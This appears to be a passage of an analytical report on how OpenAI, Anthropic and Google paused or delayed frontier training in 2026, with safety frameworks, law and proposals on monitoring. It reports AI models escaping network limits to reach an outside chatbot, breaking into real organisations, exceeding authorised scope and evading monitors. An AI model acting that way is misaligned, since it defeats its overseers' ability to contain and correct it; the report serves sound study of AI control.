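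Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that have passed its automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

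These commitments don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies.

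### Why the developers hesitate to stop alone

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast development moves, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that this situation had not yet arisen.

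The argument depends on how much more risk the other developers would take if one paused. Suppose three developers each run an independent 2% risk per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 5.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 4.0%. But if the other two become more reckless and each run a 3% risk, it returns to about 5.9%, and the pause has not made a catastrophe less likely. None of the three frameworks estimates how much more risk the others would take.

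The argument also works better for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company protects few people by withholding its own. But a rival's badly supervised agents don't make a company's own agents less dangerous. Each company that runs agents it cannot monitor adds a separate chance of an escape. A developer whose monitor has failed therefore can't argue that the harm would happen anyway, though it can still argue that it would lose influence by stopping.

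Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* disputes the point about influence too. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices because good recruits and customers expect them. Zvi replies that a leading company also pulls the others towards superintelligence, and that Amodei admits this approach still works from second place. Zvi also believes the United States leads China by more than Amodei allows for.

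Other critics doubt that a company can be held to any promise it is free to rewrite. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in May 2025, notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each safety level before it built models at the level below. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without having defined the fourth in the promised detail. Anthropic answered that it had revised the rule in October 2024 and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. A developer can therefore avoid an inconvenient duty by revising its policy, as well as by invoking a competitor clause.

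The developers' argument against stopping is strongest for an indefinite stop and much weaker for a stop of a few weeks, since even competitors a few months behind would have little time to take the lead.

### What OpenAI did from July to November

OpenAI's first pause came right after the Hugging Face break-in. In its research clusters, it paused frontier models on all jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during this period so the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

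The 7 August finding that Astra might be Critical led to another stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development. Eleven days after the finding, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure systems. It moved its safety and alignment work first.

On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the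 new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face, though the break-in had made them more urgent.

OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely between jobs. If monitored output took up half of a company's computing, the monitor would add about 10% to the total, so Constantin overstates the overhead by describing it as a fifth of the machine. The overhead still gives a developer a reason to leave some jobs unmonitored.

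In the next failure, the monitor did work. It raised an alert when a model in training got round its network limits on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule required staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that such an alarm was false.

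OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In November the company introduced Control Room, and OpenAI keeps checking whether anyone is running models outside that system.

OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security. This is the closest the company has come to declaring monitoring insufficient for a particular use. Its monitor caught the September escape, but the company still decided to contain the model and continue training without giving it a connection it could misuse.

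OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### What Anthropic and Google did

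Anthropic's measures of 31 August followed its disclosures about models that had broken into real organisations. It paused its riskier training environments, extended its monitoring and halted external cyber evaluations.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, moving the start of training for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and limited internal use of another while it continued testing.

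Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and to put its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters. By then it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur also reports that Anthropic now assesses how a significant algorithmic advance would affect monitorability before using it in training. That may be the most useful of these steps for oversight, because it is much easier for a developer to reject a design that hides a model's reasoning if it has not yet trained a model on it.

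Google, which briefly limited Gemini 4 Argon to trusted partners, does not appear to have announced a pause in training.

None of this stopped progress. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slower pace. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the news of its delay.

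### Which steps a framework required

| Step in 2026 | Did a clause require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls below its new security requirements (August) | Yes. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (August) | In part. The clause covers a Critical model, but OpenAI described a wider pause |
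| OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning with tools at Sol's level or above (August) | No, except for a model rated Critical |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (September) | Arguably for Critical models. For others, the framework calls only for a review when safeguards seem to fail |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access (October) | No specific clause |
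| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Yes, if the model is High or Critical and its safeguards were not sufficient. OpenAI cited its safety standards in general |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | No |
| Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks (November) | No. The company did not invoke either of the situations in which it has promised to delay |

OpenAI's Critical level made the company restrict Astra before it was sure of the rating. Managers chose the other steps on their own judgement, often after something had gone wrong. The companies did more than they had promised, which could count in favour of flexible frameworks. But an outsider could not have predicted any of the improvised steps, and nothing obliges either company to repeat them when a delay would cost more.

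### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's most important new practice is to write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. Google also asks for safety cases, but ties them to capability levels that a model has already reached. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the new practice in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He thinks older frameworks focused on deploying finished models and paid too little attention to what happens while a company builds them. This criticism is fair for most of the older rules, though OpenAI's own Critical level already applied during development.

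The rule now applies well beyond the largest runs. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room gives OpenAI a technical way to enforce a decision to stop.

A case of this kind is harder to make than one for a finished model, because the model does not exist yet. The developer can test the previous model, train smaller ones, and attack its own sandbox. It then has to argue that the new model will not differ too much from what it has tested. That argument may not hold. A case for Astra based on the older model Sol would have greatly underestimated Astra's control over its own reasoning.

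For this reason, a good safety case would also state what would make the developer stop the training run. OpenAI already evaluates monitorability during training, so it could, for example, test it at fixed intervals and stop if monitors missed more than a set share of planted attacks. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework it mentioned in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it can change what a case must contain without telling anyone.

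At the United Nations Security Council in September, Altman argued that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control. That is stricter than anything in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes some of their promises legally binding. But developers write these frameworks themselves. A company that promised to stop whenever its monitor missed 5% of attacks would risk a penalty each time it carried on, but it would risk very little if it had only promised to "assess" the problem. The law may therefore discourage the precise limits that would be most useful.

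It is also unclear which document counts under SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI writes that the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. In February, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed, The Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. Zvi objects that Anthropic, too, has one document for the law and another that it takes seriously.

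The European Union's Code of Practice treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, and its signatories must define tiers for the risks they assess. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code, and included a tier for models that monitoring cannot reliably contain. However, OpenAI defined the tier itself and attached no specific safeguard to it.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, under Article 55(1)(c). Such reports could show regulators how often monitors fail. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that the scope of the reporting duty depends on one uncertain definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach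 of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

Neither law tells a developer how good its monitoring has to be.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow their gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommends similar steps.

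This idea suits monitoring well because an assessor inside the company could see what an outside tester who receives a model shortly before release cannot: how employees use it, which internal agents nobody monitors, and how long staff take to answer an alarm. For example, a test of the monitor alone would have counted the September escape as a success for the monitor.

The value of an outside assessment depends on what the assessors may examine. The investigators from METR and Redwood who visited OpenAI in the summer had agreed not to judge its safeguards. The newer agreements with METR and Apollo Research do cover monitoring. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi complains that the companies have given less access than they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement costly and annoying, though he still considers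 the commitment excellent.

An assessor who finds that a monitor has failed can report the failure but cannot stop the run. To change that, a company would have to share the decision to stop a run, or a government would have to take it over.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, OpenAI and Amodei each published a proposal for common rules. Both want developers to show better safeguards before building more capable models, but they disagree about who should decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

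OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, used with other evaluations, the most promising way to define the thresholds, and that it will publish its own figures over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

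perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one.

This design separates two questions that the present frameworks tend to mix: when a developer has to stop, and what it then has to prove. Perplexity would determine when to stop, and the developer would then have to prove monitorability. It could not pass by showing a strong sandbox or good behaviour in tests instead, unless the agreed criteria allowed it.

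The measure has known faults. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who introduced the idea on 22 November, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company might also change how a model reasons and make it much harder to monitor while hardly changing its perplexity. That change would not trigger a check, so the other evaluations would have to cover it.

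Diario TI also points out that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. A shared limit depends on these details, and without them a developer under pressure could still claim that its monitoring was adequate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law set developers' obligations, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), and measures to pace frontier development. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. Public agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the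 risk was unacceptable.

The speed limit would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer used a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic will experiment on its own with a 14-day wait. That is a real improvement on the three days that Apollo Research had to examine Astra, but less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei recommends for all developers. The wait helps only if the examiners have tests that the model cannot recognise or manipulate.

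Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how the company would notice if it were wrong. Zvi supports the proposed audits but suspects that a determined company could game any risk report a legislator specified.

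The proposals are partly compatible. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability, and a law could require a regulator to examine any model that reaches an agreed threshold. OpenAI's argument for common standards also supports legislation. The company complains that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether others met comparable standards. An unverified voluntary agreement would leave it in much the same position.

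A monitor that misses one attack in three would probably fail any serious version of OpenAI's first threshold, and the law Amodei proposed would let a regulator forbid the next training run. At the start of December 2026, neither proposal was in force, and the decision was still the developer's.
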